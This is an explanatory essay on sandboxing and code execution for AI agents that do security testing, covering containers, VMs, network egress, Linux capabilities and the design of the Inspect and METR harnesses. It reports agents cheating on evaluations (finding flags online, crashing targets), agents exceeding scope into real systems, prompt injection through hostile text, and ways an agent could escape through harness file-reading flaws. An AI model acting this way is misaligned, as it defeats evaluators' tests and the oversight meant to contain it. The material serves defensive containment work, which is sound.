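# Code execution and sandboxing for AI agents that do security testing

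## What a security-testing agent is and what a sandbox does

A security-testing agent is a language model that looks for weaknesses in software or networks by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next one. Most of these actions are commands and short programs that the model writes as it goes, so it needs a computer to run them on. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running them, where the agent's code can reach only chosen parts of the host machine, the network and the data.

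*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a test in which three OpenAI models tried to take over a simulated company network named Zero Energy. The newest model's median run (a run is one attempt from a fresh start to its end) took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Nobody is going to approve commands one at a time for that long, so most of the limits have to be built into the environment where the agent runs.

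### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send anything over a network, so a program called the harness does these things for it. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with prose or with a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

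Suppose an instructor has set up a practice machine on a closed network and asks an agent which services it offers. The run might take three turns:

1. The model requests a command that checks which of the practice machine's network ports answer. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output: ports 22 and 80 are open.
2. The model requests a second command, which fetches the front page from port 80. The output includes the name of a web server.
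3. The model makes no further tool call. It writes that the machine offers remote login on port 22 and a website on port 80, and the harness ends the run.

In *Sandbox Agents*, OpenAI's documentation for its agent software, a turn is one step of the model, however much work that step starts. Limiting the number of turns therefore doesn't limit what the agent's code does, because one tool call can start a script that runs for an hour and contacts every machine on the network before the model produces any more output.

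Real agents need few tools. *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that probe a system's defences), finds two main kinds. One runs Python code, and the other runs shell commands, often on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools installed. The agents in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) had three tools for reading, creating and editing files and a fourth for running shell commands. Agents can do more than this short list suggests, because the shell can start any program in the sandbox.

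A sandbox restricts only the parts of the loop that run inside it. Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for testing models, keeps the harness outside and sends commands in. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, gives the example of a tool that lists the files in a directory. The tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the listing command runs in the sandbox. A web-search tool can therefore reach the internet even when the sandbox has no network access. OpenAI recommends a similar split for its own agents, so that logins, billing, audit logs and human approvals stay on a machine that the agent's code does not share.

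### Who runs such agents

Evaluators run security-testing agents to measure what a model can do. The usual exercise is a capture-the-flag task, in which the agent must recover a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the organiser supplies a description of the problem, a target such as a program file or a running service, and an automatic check of the flag. A cyber range is a larger exercise, a closed network of machines built as a practice target. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that on the Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were on duty.

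Developers run the same kind of test on their own models before release. In August 2026, OpenAI said that after preliminary tests of its coming Astra model, it could not rule out the "Critical" level of its risk framework. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Outside laboratories check such claims. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved every simulated network attack but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Developers also train models on security exercises, which the automatic flag check can score without a human marker.

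Security firms have a commercial reason to use these agents. Clients pay them to attack a system before somebody else does, and Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT-Agent* that manual testing has trouble keeping up with the size and complexity of modern web systems. The maintainers of a piece of software can also use an agent to look for bugs in their own code. For this, the agent needs a full set of tools for building the program and trying inputs on it, but no target network.

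### Kernels, containers, virtual machines and egress

Every program on a computer, including the agent's, depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, the memory and the running programs, or processes. A process cannot write to the disk or send a packet directly. It must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. The system calls a process is allowed to make therefore determine most of what it can do. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a simple sandbox in which a process starts, has the operating system disable most of the system calls it could make, and only then runs the risky code.

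A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users, so it looks like a separate machine to a program inside. All the containers on a host (the machine running the sandbox) send their system calls to one shared kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can weaken the isolation of every container. A virtual machine, or VM, is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called the hypervisor separates it from the host. Code that takes over the VM's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Neither barrier is perfect. Babcock and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked had had critical flaws within the previous two years.

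Network egress is traffic that leaves the sandbox. It needs its own controls because even a sound VM lets the agent's code connect to any server if internet access is open. NVIDIA advises builders to block connections to arbitrary sites, so that an attacker would need an additional exploit to send stolen data out or open a remote command line. Inspect generates a container configuration with no network access by default, but a user's custom configuration replaces it. Docker, the underlying container software, then allows outbound connections unless the user disables them.

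### Three things a sandbox may protect

Most obviously, a sandbox protects the host, the machine on which the agent's code runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists what is at stake there: the files, the processes, the network connections and any credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) within reach of the agent's code. A sandbox may also protect other people's machines, but even perfect isolation of the host does not protect them if the network is open.

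Evaluators also need a sandbox to keep the test valid. The answers have to stay hidden, and one run must not affect the next. Inspect handles the second requirement by giving every test item a new sandbox. Hiding the answers is harder. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its records of past tests for cheating, which it defines as solving a task through a gap between what the test should measure and how its makers built it. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that agents working on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, searched the internet for flags and written solutions, and that at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success achieved this way. On an internal CAISI benchmark of known vulnerabilities, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success in which the agent crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

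Cutting the internet connection stops agents from searching for answers online, but answers can still leak in other ways. CAISI found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could read. Models also learn some answers in training, because the challenges and their solutions were already public, and no sandbox can remove that knowledge. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) therefore tests agents on live competitions, whose problems are new. The penetration-testing survey draws on that comparison and puts the effect at 29 percentage points of mean success rate after excluding 71 cases of memorisation.

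Zero Energy shows that one of these protections can hold while another fails. AISI ran every attempt with the internet off, which protected the outside world well, but a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do from a foothold inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

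### Why an agent's code does harm

Sometimes an agent does damage by mistake, with no attacker involved. In a trial run for the study of local open-weight agents, the smallest model got stuck in a loop and filled the writable disk. The fix was to limit how much a run could write. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) describes accidental damage to infrastructure as still the main concern.

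In pursuing its task, an agent may also exceed its scope, meaning the systems it is permitted to access and the actions it is permitted to take. The crashed servers in the CAISI records come close to this, because the agents earned the points in a way the task's makers had not intended. NIST, CAISI's parent body, observes that being able to write and run code gives agents many such options, since code is so flexible. Rashidi cites a measurement in which coding agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions. That figure comes from ordinary programming work, and I would be wary of applying it to security testing, where the whole job is to find a way past obstacles.

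The same tendency had serious results in 2026, when agents being tested at several companies reached real systems. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* attributes this to a mismatch between the limits stated in the instructions and those the technology enforced.

The third cause is hostile text. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of words, and a web page, source code comment or log line can contain sentences meant to redirect it. Security-testing agents are more exposed than most because they spend their runs reading material from systems that may belong to an attacker. Rashidi distinguishes between what a model can be persuaded to do and what happens when its decision reaches the operating system. A hijacked model can't carry out an action the sandbox refuses, and even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing restrains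 it.

The same limits therefore help against all three causes, but some causes test them harder than others. A runaway loop stays stuck once it reaches its disk quota. An agent that must get past a barrier to finish its task may try one route after another, and so may an agent following an attacker's instructions.

### The conflict between security work and containment

Security work needs the privileges and connections that a sandbox is meant to withhold. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Dinaburg (2026) lists what a fully equipped agent has to do: download, build and debug software, search through the packages that software depends on, set up fuzzers (programs that feed a target large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks), and start services in different configurations. Several of these jobs require administrator rights or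 internet access. AISI adds that evaluators find it hard to predict which tools a model will need, so they cannot allow only a short list, and that many of its evaluations depend on outside services it does not control.

A sandbox's restrictions also limit the useful work an agent can do. The study of local open-weight agents used a container that could reach only the server that ran the agent's attempts and the server that ran the model. The container had no compiler and no Python, although *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) finds that most research projects give their agents a Python environment. The agent could not build the program under test, and in nine tasks out of ten the server's replies were its only feedback. This setup works well for comparing models on a narrow task, but it would be much less useful to a maintainer who wanted to find bugs.

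Babcock and colleagues described this trade-off in 2017, well before agents like these existed. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks, and they assumed it might falsify its tests, disable its monitors and seek resources for itself. Such a system would be harder to contain than a clumsy or overeager agent, but much of their advice still applies. They wanted several dissimilar barriers, so that one flaw would not defeat them all, and tripwires that shut the system down when it did something abnormal. They also pointed out that physically disconnecting a machine from the internet does not protect the integrity of the tests run on it.

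The paper sorts containment by how much it burdens the people who work with it. Heavy containment, such as allowing a system to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, aims for strong theoretical guarantees but gives up most of the system's usefulness. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as specialised hardware or independent real-time supervision. Light containment is simple and convenient enough for researchers to accept, and the paper's examples are virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. AISI's toolkit, which offers containers and virtual machines, is light containment on this scale.

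The paper expresses doubt that light measures would hold a superintelligent system, but predicts that they would reduce the risk from weaker ones. It treats the opposite mistake as equally worrying, which is to build a container so awkward that a researcher eventually breaks something essential to its security to get on with the work.

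## What security tasks require the agent to run

A language model can write a security test without running anything, but the text can't show whether the test works. Whether an input crashes a program depends on the program's exact version, its compiler settings and the contents of its memory at the time, and a model that can't run code has to guess all of these. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied early models as penetration testers. The models often picked the right tool but gave it the wrong settings, and sometimes named tools that did not exist.

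A fixed set of tools removes some of these errors. A developer writes one function that scans a port and another that fetches a web page, and the model only fills in the address. The harness rejects anything else, so a call to an invented tool fails at once. But the developer has to foresee every operation. If the agent finds a service that uses an undocumented protocol, neither function would help, though twenty lines of Python might be enough to communicate with it. Developers therefore usually give the agent a shell and Python, so the model can write code for operations they did not foresee.

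A shell is only as useful as the programs behind it, though, and what those programs need depends on the job.

### Five kinds of work and their needs

Packet crafting means building a network message field by field instead of leaving that to the operating system. Testers do it to see how a device handles messages that ordinary software would never send. The agent needs a packet-building library or a scanner such as nmap, and permission to use raw sockets, which the worked example below explains. It also needs a direct network path to the target, because a web proxy forwards the content of a request in new packets. A single probe takes seconds, while a scan of a large network can take hours.

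To test a suspected flaw, the agent has to run the program. For example, after reading some source code, it may think that an overlong file name will crash the program, and it can check by running the program on such a file. The agent needs the right version of the program and its libraries, usually a compiler, and often a debugger, which pauses a running program and shows its memory. If everything is already installed, the work needs no network, or only a connection to one local service. Testing may take minutes or most of a day, and the debugger has to stay open between tool calls so that the agent can continue from where it paused the program.

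Debugging can also require extra privileges. On most Linux systems, an ordinary user can debug a program they started. Attaching to other users' processes takes SYS_PTRACE, a Linux capability (one separable piece of administrator privilege). Docker containers also have a filter that permits only listed system calls, and Docker recommends keeping the default filter. This filter used to block debuggers even when users had added SYS_PTRACE. *Align default seccomp profile with selected capabilities*, an older change to Docker's code, says those users would probably switch the filter off or run the container with full privileges. With the change, the filter allows the calls that a granted capability needs. This is safer than either workaround, but it means that granting a capability can also loosen the filter.

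In reverse engineering, the agent works out what a compiled program does without its source code. A disassembler turns the machine code into readable instructions, and a decompiler tries to reconstruct something like the original source. Both need a lot of memory and disk space but no special privileges or network access. Analysing a large program can take an hour, so the sandbox should keep the results until the agent has finished with them. The risk rises if the agent also runs the program, because its behaviour may be unknown and a hostile program can attack the sandbox directly, whatever the agent intended.

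Fuzzing needs few tools but a lot of computing resources. The agent needs a fuzzer and a compiler that can build the target with extra checks, such as AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that makes a program stop with a report when it misuses memory. The fuzzer then runs for hours or days on as many processor cores as it can get, normally without external network access. Docker doesn't limit a container's memory or processor time by default, so a fuzzer can starve everything else on the host of resources unless the builder sets both limits.

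For web testing, the agent needs a browser or a scripting library that keeps cookies, so that it stays logged in while it tries different requests. Testers also use intercepting proxies, which let them inspect and alter traffic between browser and server. Some of this software has a graphical interface, which is awkward for a model that works in text. Deng and colleagues told their models to avoid such tools where possible. For indispensable ones, such as Burp Suite, a person operated the interface and wrote a description of each step. Some tests also need the target to connect back to the agent's machine, so the sandbox must allow incoming as well as outgoing traffic. A session lasts from minutes to hours, and an expired login can undo much of the work.

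A few jobs need more privilege than any of these. An agent that tests device drivers needs access to devices, and one that starts its own containers needs to run Docker inside its container, which a Docker container cannot do by default. The quick solution is Docker's "privileged" option, which grants every capability, opens every device on the host and gives the container nearly the same access to the host as a process outside it. If the job requires only one device, the builder can pass in that device by name, which is much safer.

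| Need | Work that calls for it | Protection it weakens | Narrower way to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sockets | Packet crafting, some scans | Protection of neighbouring machines against forged traffic | Grant them only to the container that sends packets, on a closed network |
| Debugging other users' processes | Testing a flaw, reverse engineering | Separation between processes, and part of the system-call filter | Start the target under the agent's own user account |
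| Running an unknown program | Reverse engineering | Protection of the host's kernel | Run it in a virtual machine of its own |
| Compilers and package downloads | Testing a flaw, fuzzing | Limits on egress | Install everything before the run starts |
| Many cores, much memory, long runs | Fuzzing | The host's ability to keep working | Cap memory, processor time and disk |
| Connections to and from a target | Web testing | Protection of systems outside the scope | Put only the target on the agent's network |
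| Devices or containers inside the container | Driver tests, multi-part services | Nearly all separation between container and host | Pass in one device, or let the harness start the services |

A single task rarely needs all of these capabilities. A fuzzing agent can work without a network once its software is installed, and a web-testing agent seldom needs a debugger. Giving every agent all of them therefore removes protections that most runs could have kept.

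### A worked example: the checksum of a ping

The ping command checks whether a machine answers. It sends an echo request, a small message defined by the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP), and waits for the reply. The request's eight-byte header holds a type (8 for an echo request), a code (0), a checksum, an identifier and a sequence number. The checksum lets the recipient detect whether the message was damaged in transit.

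To calculate the checksum, the sender treats the header as 16-bit words, adds them up and inverts every bit of the sum. If the identifier and sequence number are both 1, each is the word 0x0001 in hexadecimal (base 16, marked by the prefix 0x). The type and code together make the word 0x0800, and the checksum field counts as zero, so the sum is 0x0802. Inverting its bits is the same as subtracting it from 0xFFFF, which gives a checksum of 0xF7FD. The recipient adds up all the words, including the checksum, and accepts the message if the total is 0xFFFF.

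The next ping has sequence number 2, so the sum becomes 0x0803 and the checksum 0xF7FC. If a model writes the message as text and updates the sequence number but copies the old checksum, the recipient's total will be wrong and the recipient will discard the message. The agent sees no reply. It might well conclude that a firewall blocked the ping or that the machine is off, and plan its next steps on that basis.

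This sum is easy enough for a current model to do without running code, but longer sums leave more room for error. An ordinary Linux ping carries 56 bytes of data after the header, which adds 28 words to the sum. If the sum outgrows 16 bits, the sender must also add the overflow back into the low 16 bits. With an identifier of 0xF800 and a sequence number of 1, the words add up to 0x10001. Adding the overflow back gives 0x0002 and a checksum of 0xFFFD. Dropping the overflow instead gives a checksum of 0xFFFE, which is wrong but looks just as plausible.

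A few lines of Python handle all these cases:

```python
def checksum(words):
    total = sum(words)
    while total > 0xFFFF:
        total = (total & 0xFFFF) + (total >> 16)
    return 0xFFFF - total

for sequence in (1, 2):
    print(hex(checksum([0x0800, 0x0001, sequence])))
```

The program prints 0xf7fd and 0xf7fc. A model can still make a mistake when writing the function, but it can test the function once on a known message and then use it for a thousand others. If the model did the arithmetic in prose, it would have to get each sum right separately.

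### Who is allowed to send the packet

A program can calculate a checksum without special privileges, but it needs one to send a packet it built by hand. Normally a program gives the kernel data and a destination, and the kernel writes the headers. A raw socket lets the program write the headers itself. Using one requires the capability CAP_NET_RAW, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*. Container software usually lists this capability as NET_RAW.

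The restriction exists because a program that writes its own packet headers can put false information in them. Tenable's *5.4 Ensure that Linux kernel capabilities are restricted within containers*, a check from a security company's audit library, advises removing NET_RAW from Docker containers that don't need it, because an attacker inside could use that capability to spoof traffic.

An ordinary ping does not always need NET_RAW. Fedora's *Enable net.ipv4.ping_group_range in the kernel* (2019) describes a kernel setting that lets ordinary users send echo requests without the capability. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 3* reports that Docker has enabled this setting by default since 2020. A working ping command therefore does not prove that the agent can open raw sockets. The agent still needs NET_RAW to build any other kind of packet.

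Docker, Podman and gVisor treat the NET_RAW capability differently. Docker includes it among the 14 capabilities that a container keeps by default. Podman reduced its built-in list to 10 in version 4.4 and left NET_RAW out, on the grounds that hand-built packets could trigger errors in the network software. When Molenaar asked about the change on Podman's mailing list, in *Change in rootful userns container capabilities?*, a reply cited reported vulnerabilities that let users escape a network when the capability was on. Linux distributions can override Podman's list, and a CentOS configuration file includes NET_RAW. A builder therefore has to check the running container to find out whether it has the capability.

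gVisor is stricter still. It puts a program of its own between the container and the host's kernel, and gVisor's *Networking* explains that this program also assembles the packets, separately from the host's network software. In gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020), the developers say that they disabled raw sockets by default even for a container that has been given NET_RAW. An administrator must also start gVisor with a separate option, "--net-raw".

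The same packet-crafting script could therefore work in Docker but fail in Podman, and fail in gVisor even after someone has granted the capability. An agent that keeps getting "operation not permitted" may look incompetent to an evaluator when the configuration is at fault, so it is worth checking before the first run that the tools in the sandbox work.

### The evidence for letting models run code

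In the first experiments, a person ran the commands. Deng and colleagues divided the work of breaking into 13 practice machines into 182 sub-tasks and tested three models from 2023. An expert entered each command exactly as the model wrote it, even if it was plainly wrong, and reported the output back. The experts could adjust a command only if the model had followed the conventions of a different version of the tool. GPT-4 broke into 5 of the 13 machines and completed 95 sub-tasks, compared with 2 machines and 50 sub-tasks for Google's Bard and 1 machine and 42 sub-tasks for GPT-3.5. Across 195 trials, the most common causes of failure were losing track of earlier results (74 cases) and writing incorrect commands (55).

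PentestGPT, the tool that came out of this study, split the work among three sessions with the model. One kept a tree of tasks, one turned the next task into commands, and one condensed the output. The tool completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone and came 24th of 248 teams in a capture-the-flag competition. A person still ran the commands and could correct the task tree. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) therefore objected that human intelligence must have contributed to the success, to an unknown extent. The objection seems fair for PentestGPT but weaker for the earlier experiment, where the experts were told not to help.

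In later systems, the agent runs the tools itself instead of relying on a person. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), a retrospective that presents the newer system CAI as the next stage, calls PentestGPT's reliance on people to run the tools a bottleneck. In *AutoPentest* (2025), the agent runs shell commands automatically while a person watches and refuses the unsafe ones. Such supervision suits short tests, but not runs as long as those on Zero Energy.

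Google's Project Naptime gives a better measure of what execution adds because it tested the same models with and without execution. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, started from CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests published by Meta. In the original tests, a model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with a single input that would break it. The model could not run anything or write out its reasoning. Naptime gave the model a tool for browsing the code, a Python sandbox for calculating inputs and a debugger for watching the program respond. A separate controller checked each claimed success. An attempt could take up to 16 steps.

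GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer-overflow tests rose from 0.20 to 1.00 with Naptime, counting the best of 20 attempts in both cases. (In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.) On a harder category, advanced memory corruption, its score rose from 0.42 to 0.76. These comparisons are fairer than the headline claim of a twentyfold improvement, which compares the best of up to 20 attempts with Naptime to a single attempt in Meta's paper.

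The results for single attempts are more mixed. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 on buffer overflows, but only from 0.32 to 0.36 on memory corruption. Glazunov and Brand then found that many of the memory-corruption programs had an unintended shortcut, a check that crashed on any unusual character. With the shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on a single attempt with Naptime and 0.26 without it. The gap widened over 20 attempts, to 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without it.

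Weaker models benefited less from the tools. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score after 20 attempts rose from 0.19 without Naptime to 0.21 with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.02 to 0.99. Glazunov and Brand note that a model has to request the source, write valid Python, run the target and report the result within one attempt, and that smaller models rarely completed the whole sequence. Some of the difference came from the instructions. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when the prompt explicitly told it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

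Naptime also gave the models room to reason, feedback from the program and automatic checking at the same time as Python and the debugger, so the scores do not show how much each contributed. Glazunov and Brand acknowledge that the programs were small and that each was certain to contain a bug. The approach also worked on real software. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how the successor project found an unknown memory flaw in the database software SQLite, early enough for it to be fixed before the affected code was released.

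A simple shell tool runs a command, waits for it to finish and returns the output. This doesn't work for debuggers and interactive servers, which keep running and wait for more input. *EnIGMA* (Abramovich et al., 2024) kept such sessions open while the agent went on using its main shell. It reported that the new tools and interfaces substantially improved results on 390 capture-the-flag challenges from four collections. It also reported that agents invented the output of commands that had never run, so execution only helps if the harness makes clear which text came from the computer.

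### When fixed actions beat a raw shell

The strongest evidence against relying on a shell comes from attacks that cross a whole network. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 machines each. An agent succeeded if it obtained at least one critical asset, such as a data file or control of a key machine. The best shell-based agent, which used Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and a prompt co-written with a domain expert, succeeded on 3 networks. The Incalmo system succeeded on 37 with the same model. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

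The shell agent's logs show why it did so badly. On the networks the researchers examined closely, between 47% and 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. It spent time guessing passwords and attacking services that had no vulnerabilities. Between 6% and 41% of the tasks failed because the commands were wrong. Its context also filled up with output, and one command returned more than 30,000 characters, mostly file paths.

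Incalmo's model chooses among five actions instead of writing shell commands: scan, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, look for information, and copy data out. Conventional programs written by security experts then carry out each action. Other services keep a record of the network, work out possible routes through it, and maintain control of captured machines, so the model doesn't have to track all this in its context.

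The comparison therefore involves more than a small menu versus a shell, because Incalmo also has a great deal of expert knowledge built in, which the shell agent had to produce itself. Two other results help separate these factors. When Singer and colleagues had language models carry out the actions in place of the expert-written programs, the models did poorly, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from reliable execution. A fixed set of actions is also not enough without good planning. The researchers tried Caldera, an older attack tool with more than 1,000 ready-made actions and no language model, and it largely failed, often attacking the machine it was running on.

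The test also suited fixed actions because nobody was defending the networks, and exploits already existed for their known vulnerabilities. An agent looking for a new flaw in a program has no ready-made action to choose. Like the Naptime models, it has to work out new inputs and try them.

It is uncertain whether Incalmo's advantage still holds for the models of 2026. Singer and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but could not include GPT-5 because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks. AISI's Zero Energy runs have since shown that newer models can carry an attack across many machines. Those runs compared models, not tool sets, so they don't show whether Incalmo's actions would have made the newer models faster or more reliable.

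Two findings give some reason to expect the gap to shrink. Incalmo's actions let even a small model, Haiku 3.5, succeed on most of the networks, which suggests that the actions make up for weaknesses that are smaller in stronger models. In Naptime, stronger models gained the most from open-ended tools. If both patterns continue, a free shell should become relatively more useful as models improve. A proper test would run a 2026 model on Singer and colleagues' networks with each interface, under the same time and cost limits.

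### What a smaller tool set would gain in containment

Even if a shell performs as well, a builder might prefer fixed actions for safety. The harness can check the address in a scan request against an allowlist before running the scan. Checking a shell command is much harder, because the command may start a script that works out its targets as it runs. A log of fixed actions is also easier to read than a log of scripts. Finally, the builder can grant privileges to the tool alone, so that the scanner can use raw sockets but the agent's own code cannot.

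Incalmo gives its model a short list of actions, but the model combines them by writing Python functions, which the harness then runs. These functions may use Python's whole standard library, including the parts that open files and network connections. A short list of actions therefore does not limit what code the model can run unless the builder also confines the process that runs the functions.

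High-level actions can also have serious effects. One request to move to another machine can find an exploit, run it and install remote-control software, which is far more than most shell commands do. If the address is wrong, expert-written execution code makes damage more likely. The code behind each tool also needs scrutiny, particularly if it runs outside the sandbox with wider access than the agent has. A tool that pastes the model's text into a shell command without checking it lets the model run arbitrary shell commands.

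A mixed design often makes more sense than either extreme. The agent gets a shell and Python in a container with few privileges, and separate tools perform the few operations that need more. For the ping example, the builder would remove NET_RAW from the agent's container and run a small service next to it that sends echo requests to approved addresses. The service would let the agent choose the address and sequence number, but not forge the sender or send other kinds of packets. That is enough to check which machines are up, but packet crafting would still need raw sockets on a network where forged traffic can do no harm.

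## How existing frameworks execute the agent's code

An agent's harness has to carry each command from the model into the sandbox and return the result, whatever tools the agent has. Inspect, AISI's framework, is a convenient example because its code and documentation are public and other evaluators rely on it. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do, has built a cloud platform on Inspect.

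### One command from start to finish

In Inspect, the model would fetch the front page of the practice machine from the first section by calling a tool named bash() with the text "curl http://target/", where curl is a standard program for fetching web pages.

As UK AISI's *Custom Tools* explains, Inspect answers the request by calling a Python function. It first checks the arguments against the tool's definition, and the call fails if an argument is missing or has the wrong type.

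The next step, approval, is optional. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* describes three kinds of approver: a person at the terminal, an automatic rule, and a function that the evaluator writes. An approver can accept the call, change its arguments, reject it, pass it to the next approver or end the run. After a rejection, Inspect gives the model an explanation and the model can try something else. A typical policy sends shell and Python commands to a person and approves everything else automatically. The automatic approval is needed because Inspect rejects any call that no approver covers.

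Once the command is approved, the bash() tool starts a new shell in the sandbox, runs curl and waits for it to finish. The tool has no time limit unless the evaluator sets one. The capture-the-flag example in UK AISI's *Standard Tools* sets a limit of three minutes. If a command runs past the limit, the model receives a timeout error instead of a normal result.

Two size limits then apply to the output. The first is 10 MB per output stream, which keeps a runaway command from exhausting the evaluation process's memory. Inspect's built-in providers enforce it by discarding the beginning of the output. The second limit, max_tool_output, is much smaller and determines how much of the result the model sees.

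In this example the web page is short, so all of it goes into the conversation and the model takes its next turn. If something goes wrong, Inspect sends the model the errors it might be able to fix, such as a timeout, a refused permission or binary output in place of text. A lost connection to the container software, which the model can't fix, ends the run with an error that the model doesn't see. This is sensible for an evaluation, since a broken container isn't evidence about the model's ability.

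After the run, Inspect removes the containers and networks it created. An evaluator who wants to see what the agent left behind can turn off this cleanup and open a shell in the container. Interrupting an evaluation from the keyboard can also leave containers running, and Inspect has a separate command to remove them.

Some agent programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, run their own loop. UK AISI's Inspect can run these programs inside the sandbox and relay their requests to the model, but it doesn't execute their tool calls, so it can't approve them in the usual way. Instead, it reviews each model response before the agent program receives it. If it rejects one call, it discards all the calls in that response, and three rejected responses in a row end the run. The log of such a run shows that Inspect approved a command, but not that the command ran. Codex CLI also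 has a mode in which the model submits a whole script. Inspect's approval policy covers the request to run the script, but not the calls that the script then makes to tools outside the sandbox.

### Why the harness and the credentials stay outside

Inspect's own process needs the credentials for calling the model, the expected answers, the approval policy and the log, none of which the agent should ever have. An agent that could reach that process might run up a bill on the evaluator's account, read the flag or edit the record of what it had done. A model could do this without being malicious, because reading the flag from a readable file is the shortest way to finish the task.

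METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the same separation in Hawk, METR's cloud platform. The trusted runner makes all calls to the model, and the sandbox has neither a model key nor the address of the server that relays those calls. The runner doesn't have a key from the model's provider either. It logs in to METR's relay with a short-lived token, and Hawk rejects any evaluation whose configuration contains a key.

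The split also lets operators switch off the sandbox's network entirely. The harness sends its commands through the container software rather than over the sandbox's network, so the agent can keep working without a connection. However, METR leaves the runner's internet access open because the runner has to reach the model and install packages, so an agent that got into the runner would gain that access too.

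An agent trying to reach the harness from inside the sandbox would probably use its own output, the only thing that regularly crosses the boundary. The harness reads text and files the agent produces, and the agent can choose their content, size and names. When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, it named such attacks on Inspect's Python code as a future risk.

UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several relevant repairs from October 2026:

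- Until version 0.3.281, reading a file from a Docker sandbox could make Inspect unpack an archive on the host whose contents the agent controlled, and this could fill the host's disk. Inspect no longer unpacks such archives there.
- Until version 0.3.286, Inspect read files from Docker containers with administrator rights. An agent could have left a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) in place of a log, and Inspect might then have read a protected file on its behalf. Reads now use the container's ordinary user by default.
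- Since version 0.3.280, Inspect has refused by default to give a container write access to a folder on the host. AISI explains that an agent with such access could rewrite the sandbox's configuration file and so give later runs more privileges.

These entries record repairs and contain no reports of an agent using the flaws. They show that a mature harness, written by people who had this risk in mind, still had gaps in its file-reading code. An evaluator who writes a custom tool or scorer should expect to make similar mistakes. It helps to read files with the same user account as the agent's tools, cap their size, and execute or import anything the agent wrote only inside the sandbox.

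A few tools run outside the sandbox by design. One is web search, as the first section explained. Another is Inspect's code_execution() tool, which runs Python on the model provider's servers, where the evaluator's network rules have no effect.

### The sandbox interface and its providers

Inspect's tools don't need to know whether they are working with a container or a virtual machine. Every type of sandbox offers the same basic operations: execute a command, read a file and write a file. A tool uses them like this:

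```python
result = await sandbox().exec(
    ["curl", "-s", "http://target/"], timeout=180
)
notes = await sandbox().read_file(
    "/home/agent/notes.txt", user="agent"
)
```

A provider is the software that carries out these operations for one type of sandbox, and it also creates and removes the sandboxes. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* divides this work into stages. The provider does slow preparation, such as building the container's disk image, once for each configuration. It then creates a sandbox at the start of each run and removes it at the end. After all the runs, a final step removes anything that an interruption left behind.

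Inspect's usual starting point is its built-in Docker provider, which runs containers on a single machine. The containers are described in a Compose file, Docker's format for defining one or more containers. By default, the number of sandboxes running at once is limited to twice the number of processors on the machine. Inspect checks that the Docker version has the features it needs, but the evaluator must make sure that security updates are installed.

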